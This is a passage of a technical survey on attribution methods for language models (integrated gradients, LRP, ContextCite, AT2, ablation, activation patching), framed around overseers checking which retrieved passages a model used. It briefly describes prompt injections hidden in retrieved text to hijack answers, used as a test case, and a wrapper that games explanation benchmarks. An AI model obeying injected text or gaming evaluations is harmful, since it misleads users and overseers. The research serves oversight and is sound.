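### Completeness and baselines

That total is known in advance. Integrated gradients satisfy an axiom called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness puts the scores in the same unit as the model's output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the axiom gives meaning to the scores' size and sign. But it fixes only their sum, which can be divided among the tokens in many ways.

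Suppose the Eiffel Tower prompt works like this. Let $p$ stand for the passage with the date and $q$ for the words "Eiffel Tower" in the question, which trigger recall from memory. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the score for "1889" is $F = \min(1, p + q)$, so either would be enough. With both present, every gradient is zero. What a sum along a path gives depends on where the path starts and which way it goes:

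| Path to the full prompt | Passage | Question | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing, both growing together | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| From nothing, passage first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From nothing, question first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| From the question alone, adding the passage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients use the straight path, so they give the first row if the baseline is an empty prompt and the last row if the baseline is the prompt without the passage. The choice of baseline alone therefore determines whether the passage gets half the credit or none.

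Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path because it preserves symmetry, meaning that two inputs that play the same role and have the same values get the same score. They prove that no other single path always does this. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, also preserves symmetry but can give different scores. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective.

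"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, uses a black image as the baseline for images. For text, it recommends setting every embedding to zero, which doesn't correspond to any real input. The reason given is that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the limit of unimportance. That may be true, but the path from zero still passes through vectors that don't correspond to any word. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because the baseline can't be tuned without already knowing the right explanation.

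A more natural baseline is the same prompt with "1887" in place of "1889" in the passage. Only one token's embedding then differs, so by completeness that token's score equals the change in $F$ between the two prompts. The score is useful, but running the model once on each prompt gives the same number without gradients.

### Passing credit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also starts from the output and works back, but it passes along shares of credit instead of derivatives. The whole logit is the credit at the top. Each layer divides what it receives among its inputs, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what constant terms absorb. In a linear layer, each input gets credit in proportion to what it contributed:

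$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

Here $z_i w_{ij}$ is input $i$'s contribution to neuron $j$, $z_j$ is the neuron's total, $R$ is credit and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron with 4 units of credit received 6 from one input and 2 from another, the first input gets 3 units of credit and the second gets 1.

Attention needs a further rule because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. An earlier version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the credit to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proposed, gives half to each, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A token can therefore receive credit for influencing where a head attends, as well as for what the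 head copied. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass.

The equal split makes each factor's credit depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If a network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the 4 gets 12 units of credit and the others get 6 each. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, the 2 gets 12, even though the function is the same. Integrated gradients avoid this because they depend only on the function. The paper also compares two small attention networks, without softmax, that shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, when it should have been 1.

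They then compared several methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how removing each token on its own changes the output. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was about 0.25 for both methods. Integrated gradients had a correlation at or near zero on both short and longer reviews.

You et al. treat leave-one-out as the truth that the other methods approximate, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. They removed words cumulatively, in the order each method ranked them, and measured how well the ranking separated words that mattered from words that didn't. AttnLRP scored 0.83 on the short reviews and 6.36 on the long ones, compared with 0.78 and 3.14 for leave-one-out. Removing one word at a time can miss words that back each other up, so a low correlation with leave-one-out doesn't show which of the two measures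 is wrong.

### A gradient method for text generators

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce Grad-ELLM, a method for models that write one token after another. At each step it takes the logit $\ell$ of the token the model is about to write and scores each earlier token $i$ in each layer:

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_c}\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big).$$

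The vector $o$ is the attention output at the final position, $v_i$ is token $i$'s value vector, $\lambda_i$ is the token's weight, and the sum runs over the vectors' entries. The method then adds up the scores from several layers. Multiplying by gradients accounts for the value vectors' length and direction, which raw attention weights do not reflect. The ReLU discards tokens that counted against the answer.

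Two features make the scores harder to interpret as evidence use. First, for $\lambda_i$, Huang and Chan replace the model's attention weights with a flatter measure of how well query and key match, to bring out tokens that resemble the ones the model attended to. A passage that repeats the date could then get credit even if the head took almost no information from it. Second, the scores from later layers, like raw attention weights, apply to positions rather than to words.

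Huang and Chan tested the method by blanking out tokens at random, with probabilities that depended on the tokens' scores, and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Earlier tests of this kind had favoured methods with high average scores, because these kept more words. In one such test, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while a standard gradient method kept about 20. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words.

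When the test removed high-scoring words, Grad-ELLM had the best average on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.919 compared with 0.779 for random scores. On Mistral-7B it barely beat random scores, 0.520 compared with 0.499, and random scores beat every method on one of the five datasets. When the test kept high-scoring words, Grad-ELLM did worse than gradient times input on both models. Huang and Chan also used the same measures to choose the number of layers for each dataset and model, which probably inflates their method's scores. Grad-ELLM is fast, though, taking 0.32 seconds to score a film review, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45 for a method that zeroes tokens one by one.

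### Randomising the weights

If a score describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the maps of important pixels at each stage.

The plain gradient map changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map for random weights as for trained ones. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. Once the top layers were random, the signed scores from both methods had almost no correlation with the originals, but the absolute values still showed the outline of the bird in the picture. This happens because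 both methods multiply by the input, and the outline stays visible even when the picture is multiplied by noise.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Integrated gradients for such a network still traced the handwritten digit in the input image, and an analyst could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare some of these maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

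Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave gradients unmodified do respond to randomised weights. Heat maps over words have no outline to preserve, but gradient times input could favour tokens with large embeddings for a similar reason. Passing the check shows only that a method's scores depend on the weights, and they could still depend on them in the wrong way.

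### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines what we can infer from an attribution score about how a model would behave on a different input. This is difficult even when the model has only one input feature. Suppose the feature's baseline is 0, its actual value is 2, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. The first model's output rises at a constant rate. The second's climbs to 2 by the halfway point, then falls at a constant rate, passing 1 at the actual value. By completeness, the feature's score is 1 in both models. But raising the input to 2.5 increases the first model's output to 1.25 and lowers the second's to 0.5, so we can't predict the direction of the change from the score.

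The theorem generalises this. It requires three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if one model's output is a weighted sum of two others', its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP qualify.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model can behave one way near the input and quite differently further away. Even moderately sized neural networks meet this condition.
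- The baseline lies outside the region that the question is about.

Now suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that raising a feature would raise the output, or that it would lower it. For any decision rule, the worst-case rates of correct decisions under the two hypotheses satisfy

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

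Tossing a coin achieves 1. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to spotting features a model relies on spuriously and to advising people on what to change to get a different decision.

This means that no way of reading complete and linear scores can be reliable for every model in the class. It doesn't show that the scores mislead on most trained models, which nobody designed as counterexamples. Someone who knew that a model was close to linear between the baseline and the input could infer its slope from the score. But they couldn't learn that from the score itself, and nobody generally knows it for a large language model.

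*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, on feature rankings. When features carry overlapping information and equally good models rely on them differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across all the models, and complete, meaning it orders every pair of features. An overseer studying one fixed model can give up stability across models more easily than a scientist who wants to learn which features matter in the world.

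### Narrower questions

The plain gradient is not complete, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. They prove separately that it is reliable for small enough changes to the input. They advise stating the task first. Once the task is stated, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better than a complicated attribution method.

Stating the question can also resolve an objection. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that gradients, LRP and integrated gradients all give credit to variables with no statistical relation to the prediction target. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, a second records only the noise, and a model subtracts the second from the first. The gradient for the second sensor is −1, although its readings alone contain no information about the signal. Crediting that sensor is an error if the question is which variables are informative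 about the signal, but correct if the question is what the model used.

A gradient method can therefore be useful for a narrower question if it has been tested on that question. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested how well attribution methods find the words to rewrite to change a model's classification. They masked the 10% of words with the highest scores, had a second language model fill the gaps to change the label, and masked more if that failed, up to half the text. On short film reviews, they had to mask an average of 33.5% of the words using the gradient norm and 44.6% using random scores. (Integrated gradients did no better than random, but they used only five steps, well below the recommended minimum.) On news articles, they had to mask 42.9% using the gradient norm and 44.0% using random scores.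 The gradient norm is thus a reasonable way to find words to rewrite in short film reviews, but is unlikely to help much with news articles.

### Nudges and whole passages

Whether a model used a retrieved passage depends on how its output would respond to a large, discrete change, such as removing the passage or replacing "1889" with "1899". Summing gradient times input over the passage's tokens gives a first-order estimate of how $F$ would change if all their embeddings shrank to zero. The estimate is good only if $F$ stays nearly linear as the embeddings shrink. Researchers use the same method to approximate activation patching with less compute, using values from another run in place of zero.

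An overseer with a hundred passages could compute gradients once, then delete or edit only the passages with high scores. This saves a lot of computation, but the model may still have used some of the skipped passages, because saturation can give a decisive passage a score near zero.

If "1889" has a large gradient, small changes to its embedding would shift the logit difference. The model might still answer "1889" if someone changed the date to "1899" or deleted the passage. Integrated gradients assign each input a share of the change in output along a chosen path, and that share can be correct for the path but differ from the effect of deleting that input. In the example with $p$ and $q$, the passage gets half the credit when the baseline is an empty prompt, even though deleting the passage changes nothing.

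## Removing sources or components and measuring the change

Gradients can only estimate the effect of deleting a passage, but an overseer can measure it by deleting the passage and running the model again. Researchers use this method, called ablation, on both sources in the prompt and components inside the model. Ablation is an experiment, unlike reading attention weights or gradients, but its result depends on what replaces the removed part.

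### Scores from deletion

Let $C$ be the set of sources in the prompt and $R$ the answer the model wrote when it had all of them. The model does not write a new answer after a deletion. Instead, the researcher feeds in the shortened prompt followed by the original answer, and multiplies the probabilities the model now gives to the answer's tokens. (The question stays in the prompt throughout, so the notation leaves it out.) The leave-one-out score of source $i$ is the drop in log-probability when only that source is missing:

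$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{i\}).$$

Two related scores come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. They apply to a whole set of sources $T$, usually the ones that some attribution method ranked highest. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of dropping $T$, and sufficiency the effect of keeping nothing else:

$$\text{Comp}(T) = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T), \qquad \text{Suff}(T) = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid T).$$

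Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the sources in $T$ were enough. ERASER uses plain probabilities, but log probabilities are easier to work with for long answers, whose probabilities are tiny. ERASER also averages each score over five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so that the result doesn't depend on a single one.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower prompt contains one sentence with the opening date, one about the World's Fair and one about ticket prices. The probabilities below are invented.

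| Sentences kept | Probability of "1889" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Tickets | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Fair | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Fair, tickets | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Date | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Date, tickets | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Date, fair | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| All three | 0.98 | 3.89 |

Deleting the date sentence lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.73, so its leave-one-out score is $\log 0.98 - \log 0.73 = 0.29$. The fair sentence scores 0.03 and the ticket sentence 0. If $T$ contains only the date sentence, its comprehensiveness is also 0.29 and its sufficiency is 0.03, since the date sentence alone gives nearly the same probability as the full prompt.

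If the model had given "1889" a probability of 0.98 from memory alone, every score would probably be close to zero. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) found that four attribution methods fail in this way when the context repeats what the model already knows.

### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs a run for every source, and it tests each source only with all the others present. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed removing random groups of sources instead:

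1. Let the model answer once with the full context, and split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with probability ½.
3. For each subset, compute the probability $p$ of the original answer and convert it to a logit, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. A straight line can run past 0 or 1, which a probability can't, so logits are easier to fit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present.
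5. Read each source's weight in that model as its attribution score.

With $v_{ji} = 1$ if subset $j$ contains source $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_j$ for the logit measured on subset $j$, the fit chooses the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i| .$$

The last term makes this a LASSO regression. It penalizes every weight and so pushes small ones to exactly zero.

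Three sources have only eight subsets, so suppose we use each row of the table once. Without the penalty, a source's weight is the average logit of the four rows that include it minus the average of the four that don't. For the date sentence, that is $3.42 - 0.51 = 2.91$. The fair sentence gets 0.96 and the ticket sentence 0.01. With ContextCite's setting of $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty lowers the first two weights by 0.04, to 2.87 and 0.92, and the ticket sentence's weight to zero.

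By these weights, the date sentence matters about three times as much as the fair sentence, while by the leave-one-out scores it matters more than nine times as much. The difference comes from using logits instead of log-probabilities, not from the regression. Log-probability changes little as the probability nears 1, so going from 0.95 to 0.98 barely raises it, whereas the logit rises by almost 1. Leave-one-out on logits would have given scores of 2.90 and 0.95, which is also a ratio of about three. Anyone comparing scores between papers has to check which scale they are on.

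A real prompt has too many subsets to test them all. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because a statement typically depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs required grows in proportion to the number of sentences the statement depends on, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. ContextCite still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer.

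On question answering and summarization, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat average attention, gradient norms, text similarity and leave-one-out. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The evaluation measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when the top-scoring sources were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effects of further random deletions. Because both metrics are based on deletion, the results show that ContextCite predicts deletion effects well but can't establish that those effects are the right measure of use.

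One way to test these methods is to check whether the top-ranked sentence matches the one people have labelled as containing the answer. This avoids using removal to judge a removal method, but the labels show which sentence supports the answer, which may not be the one the model used. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) reports that, on this test, removing one sentence at a time and measuring the shift in the model's whole output distribution beat competing methods, including ContextCite, by about 10.7% on average.

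Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in retrieved text to hijack the answer, are a better check because the experimenter has planted the cause. In 91 successful attacks of one kind on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first 90 times. On twenty handcrafted attacks against Phi-3-mini, it did so 90% of the time. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire, rather than to the attack. The model also refused when the attack was removed.

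Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe some failures of their own method. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence may get no source, because the first still supplies the year. A linear model also can't represent sources that back each other up. Users can test for this by holding out a few subsets of sources and checking the linear model's predictions on them.

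A high score also doesn't show that the model used a sentence's content, since the sentence may only have helped the model recall the answer from memory. In the invented example, the sentence about the fair gets a weight of 0.92 even though it doesn't contain the opening date. The weight correctly reflects the sentence's effect on the answer, but it is a poor reason to cite the sentence for the date.

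### Predicting deletion effects from attention

ContextCite has to run the model dozens of times for each new answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry moved that cost into a training stage. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$ by a weighted sum over all the attention heads $h$ in all the layers $l$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, \text{Attn}_{lh}(s).$$

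Here $\text{Attn}_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the answer's tokens pay to the source's tokens in that head, and the coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ is how much to trust that head. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example prompts, removed a random group of tokens from each prompt 32 times, and adjusted $\theta$ until the scores predicted how the answer's probability had changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but the learned coefficients can then score the sources for a new answer without any deletions.

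AT2 did about as well as ContextCite with many deletions, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was again poor. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked roughly as well as those learned from the task itself. Scoring an answer with AT2 took less than half as long as one run of the model, while ContextCite needed at least 32 runs. The time saved makes up for AT2's training time after roughly 2,000 answers.

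Attention therefore carries a good deal of information about the effect of deleting a source, and averaging over heads loses much of it. But AT2 had to learn from deletions which heads were useful. These were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer would have to repeat the training for each new model.

AT2 also has limitations that more training data might not fix. It ignores interactions between sources. And if a model finds "cat" and "dog" similarly likely, it will probably attend to the evidence for both, so the attention weights don't show which evidence favoured the word it wrote. Like gradients, AT2 seems best suited to shortlisting passages to test by deletion.

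### Removing parts of the model

The same experiment works on an attention head or an MLP layer, but the experimenter has to replace the component's output with another vector, because later layers use that output as input.

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | Its average output over a set of prompts |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random |
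| Optimal | The fixed vector that best preserves the model's predictions |

Experimenters can also take the replacement from a prompt carefully matched to the original, which is a form of activation patching.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information that later layers needed, and spoofing, which inserts information that misleads them. Suppose a head normally passes on the date 1889, and the experimenter resamples its output from a prompt about the Statue of Liberty. The later layers might then receive "1886" rather than no date, and the false date would partly explain a worse answer.

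Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least harm. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how far apart the two are, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big).$$

Ablation with $a^*$ can't have a larger effect than zero or mean ablation, which also use constants. It can't have a larger effect than resampling either, because resampling averages the effect over many constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Like the other replacements, $a^*$ contains no information about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from the other methods to spoofing.

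"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, the optimal-ablation effect was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resampling effect and 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect. By this measure, most of the effect of zeroing a typical component came from the inserted zeros disrupting the model, not from the loss of the component's information.

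Optimal ablation may not suit every experiment, because it can hide the importance of a component that does the same useful thing for every prompt in the test, such as signalling that a name comes next. A well-chosen constant can do that job, so the component looks unimportant, while zeroing it would show that the model needs it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a clear example for resampling. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zeroing it destroys the positions, but resampling leaves them intact because they are the same in every prompt. The connection therefore tests as necessary with zeroing but not with resampling, and both results are correct.

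Miller and colleagues also re-examined a well-known circuit, a set of components that other researchers had proposed as GPT-2's mechanism for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. When those researchers replaced the outputs of everything outside the circuit with averages, 87% of the logit difference between the two names remained. When Miller and colleagues varied the procedure, such as by ablating connections instead of whole components, some scores rose above 100% and others fell below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. A claim that a component matters is incomplete without a description of what replaced the component's output.

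Ablating a component measures how much that component affects the output, but an overseer wants to know whether the model used a particular passage. Suppose the logit difference between "1889" and "1887" is 3 with the passage in the prompt, and zeroing one attention head reduces it to 1. The head affects the answer, but it might be processing the question or carrying a date that an earlier layer retrieved from the model's weights. One check is to zero the same head with the passage removed. If the difference then falls from 2 to 0, zeroing the head has the same effect with or without the passage. This is evidence against the claim that the head was relaying the passage, but it isn't decisive, because the head could relay a date from the passage in one run and from the weights in the other.

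Blocking only the head's attention to the passage is a more specific test, because the head can still attend to everything else. If this has no effect, the model may still have used the passage through other heads.

### Does deletion measure surprise?

The main objection to all these methods is that removal creates off-distribution inputs. The answer's probability may fall because the evidence is missing or because the damaged prompt disrupted the model.

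Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how unfamiliar such inputs are. They altered the words that an attribution method had ranked highest in short film reviews, and counted a review as off-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original reviews. These are the shares for words chosen by gradient norm, in two versions of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma:

| Alteration | Fine-tuned on the task | General instruction-following |
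|---|---|---|
| Deleting the words | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Replacing them with a mask marker | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Blocking attention to them | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Rewriting them with a second model (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The objection is weak for the fine-tuned model but strong for the general one, which is closer to what people use. When other attribution methods chose which words to delete, plain deletion made as many as 81.4% of the reviews off-distribution. The figures are a concern for AT2 in particular, because its training runs block attention to random tokens in much the same way.

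The way evidence is removed also affects which attribution methods look good. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rankings of the methods stayed consistent when different models did the rewriting, but changed substantially when they used deletion or markers instead. This is a good argument for evaluating attribution methods on fluent rewrites. Unlike deletion, though, a rewrite can add new evidence. Changing "1889" to "1887" removes support for one answer and adds support for another, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, so the effect no longer measures only the lost evidence.

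Removing whole sentences partly answers the objection that ablation produces unnatural inputs, because the remaining sentences are still grammatical. But the removal can change their meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Removing whole retrieved passages is safer, because searches routinely return four passages instead of five, and the passages rarely refer to one another. The objection is therefore weakest for the question that matters most to an overseer of a retrieval system, namely which passages the model used, at least when only one or two are removed.

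Unfamiliar inputs also make the scores easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects when words have been removed from a text and changes the classifier's output only then. On one dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of explanations made of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing accuracy on intact texts.

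Researchers who intervene on a model's internal states often compare the intervention with an irrelevant one of equal size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which manipulates the direction that encodes which language a model is writing in, uses random directions of matched size as a control. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), replacing the internal state at one token position recovered 24.3% of a model's stated confidence, while the same replacement one position later recovered none. The two states had been equally close to normal, so general disruption can't explain the difference.

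Such controls don't rule out every error. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining values from real runs can produce a state the model doesn't normally reach. If normal states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it is a serious problem if the abnormal state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use and that happens to produce the expected answer. A random change of the same size would probably not activate that pathway, so the experiment would pass its control and still describe a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

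## Activation patching

Ablating a head removes all the information it carries, so a large effect doesn't show which piece of information mattered. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the head's output with its output from a run on a second prompt. The second prompt differs from the original in one respect, ideally a single fact, so the information the two prompts share stays roughly the same.

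### The procedure and its score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations, the vectors that its components produce.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on a prompt with the key fact changed, and record the output.
3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one.

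Suppose the passage in the clean Eiffel Tower prompt gives the year as "1889", and the corrupted prompt has "1887" in the same place. (The two versions need the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.) The logit difference between "1889" and "1887" is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Patching in the clean output of one attention head raises it from −2 to 1. The head's score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

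$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = 0.6 .$$

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The experimenter then repeats the patched run for every other component of interest. The scores need not add up to 1, because several components along the same path can each restore most of the difference.

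The components that activation patching can find depend on how the second prompt differs from the first. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with its language. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds components that select which fact about the landmark to recall. Zeroing a component could disturb all three functions at once.

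### Restoring and disrupting

The experimenter can also patch in the other direction, by running the clean prompt and overwriting one activation with its corrupted value. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the clean answer, and disrupting it tests whether it is necessary for keeping that answer. Researchers call these methods denoising and noising, even when they add no noise. If disrupting the same head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, the change is $1/5 = 0.2$ of the gap, a third of the effect of restoring the head.

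Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain such mismatches. Suppose a later component takes the date from two heads, A and B:

| What the later component needs | Restoring A alone | Disrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Clean answer returns | No change |
| A and B | No change | Clean answer lost |

They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, disrupting each part in turn shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron brings the answer back because its clean activation already reflects both words. For the same reason, restoring the final residual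 stream always gives a score of 1.

Both results depend on the chosen pair of prompts. A head that restores "1889" does so while the model is already answering a question about the Eiffel Tower, and its output alone would not produce the date. Components that make the model write a year at all would probably score close to zero, because both prompts call for a year.

### The corruption, the metric and the site

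Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping those words for similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower example. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored MLP layers in groups of five. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits an earlier claim that factual recall mostly happens in early-to-middle layers, but the peak was hard to see with swapped words. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

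Adding noise may put the model into states it doesn't normally reach. In GPT-2 small, one early head helps complete sentences like the one about Mary and John by attending from the second mention of a name to the first. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention, this attention pattern largely disappeared and, judging by its score, the head seemed to hurt performance. They call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping words instead of adding noise because both prompts are then ordinary text. Swapping also gave a sharper peak than noise on some arithmetic tasks.

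The choice of metric can also change how components rank. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so probabilities exaggerate the effects of components that act near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences but warn about one kind of false positive. In the Eiffel Tower example, a patch that broke the model and left both years equally likely would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0, scoring 0.4 without restoring any knowledge of the date. Checking the log-probability of each answer separately can reveal this.

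The third choice is where in the model to patch. Researchers usually start with the whole residual stream at one position, then narrow the search to layers, heads or neurons. In path patching, they pass the replaced activation to only one later component. This can distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that affects it only through another head.

Patching one site at a time doesn't show whether a component would have the same effect if another component changed. Suppose head B copies its value, $b$, from head A's value, $a$, and both start at 0. Patching A to 1 also makes B equal to 1, while patching B to 1 leaves A at 0. The output is 1 in both experiments whether its formula is $b$ or $b + a(b - a)$. To tell the two formulas apart, the experimenter has to control both heads, for example by setting A to 1 and holding B at 0, which gives 0 for $b$ and −1 for $b + a(b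 - a)$.

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ran the missing combinations for a pair of heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John sentences. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. This result is reassuring, but it covers one connection in a small model, and they treat it as exploratory.

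A high score also doesn't show that the information originated at the patched site. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can look important because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers. To find where training stored a capability, they copy weights, rather than activations, from a specialised model into the base model.

### The dispute over patching a single direction

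A layer's activation carries many pieces of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within it. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{corrupted}} + \big((a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot v\big)\, v .$$

Patching along a direction $v$ sets the activation's component along $v$ to its value in the clean run and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search finds $v$ by training it until the patch changes the output as intended.

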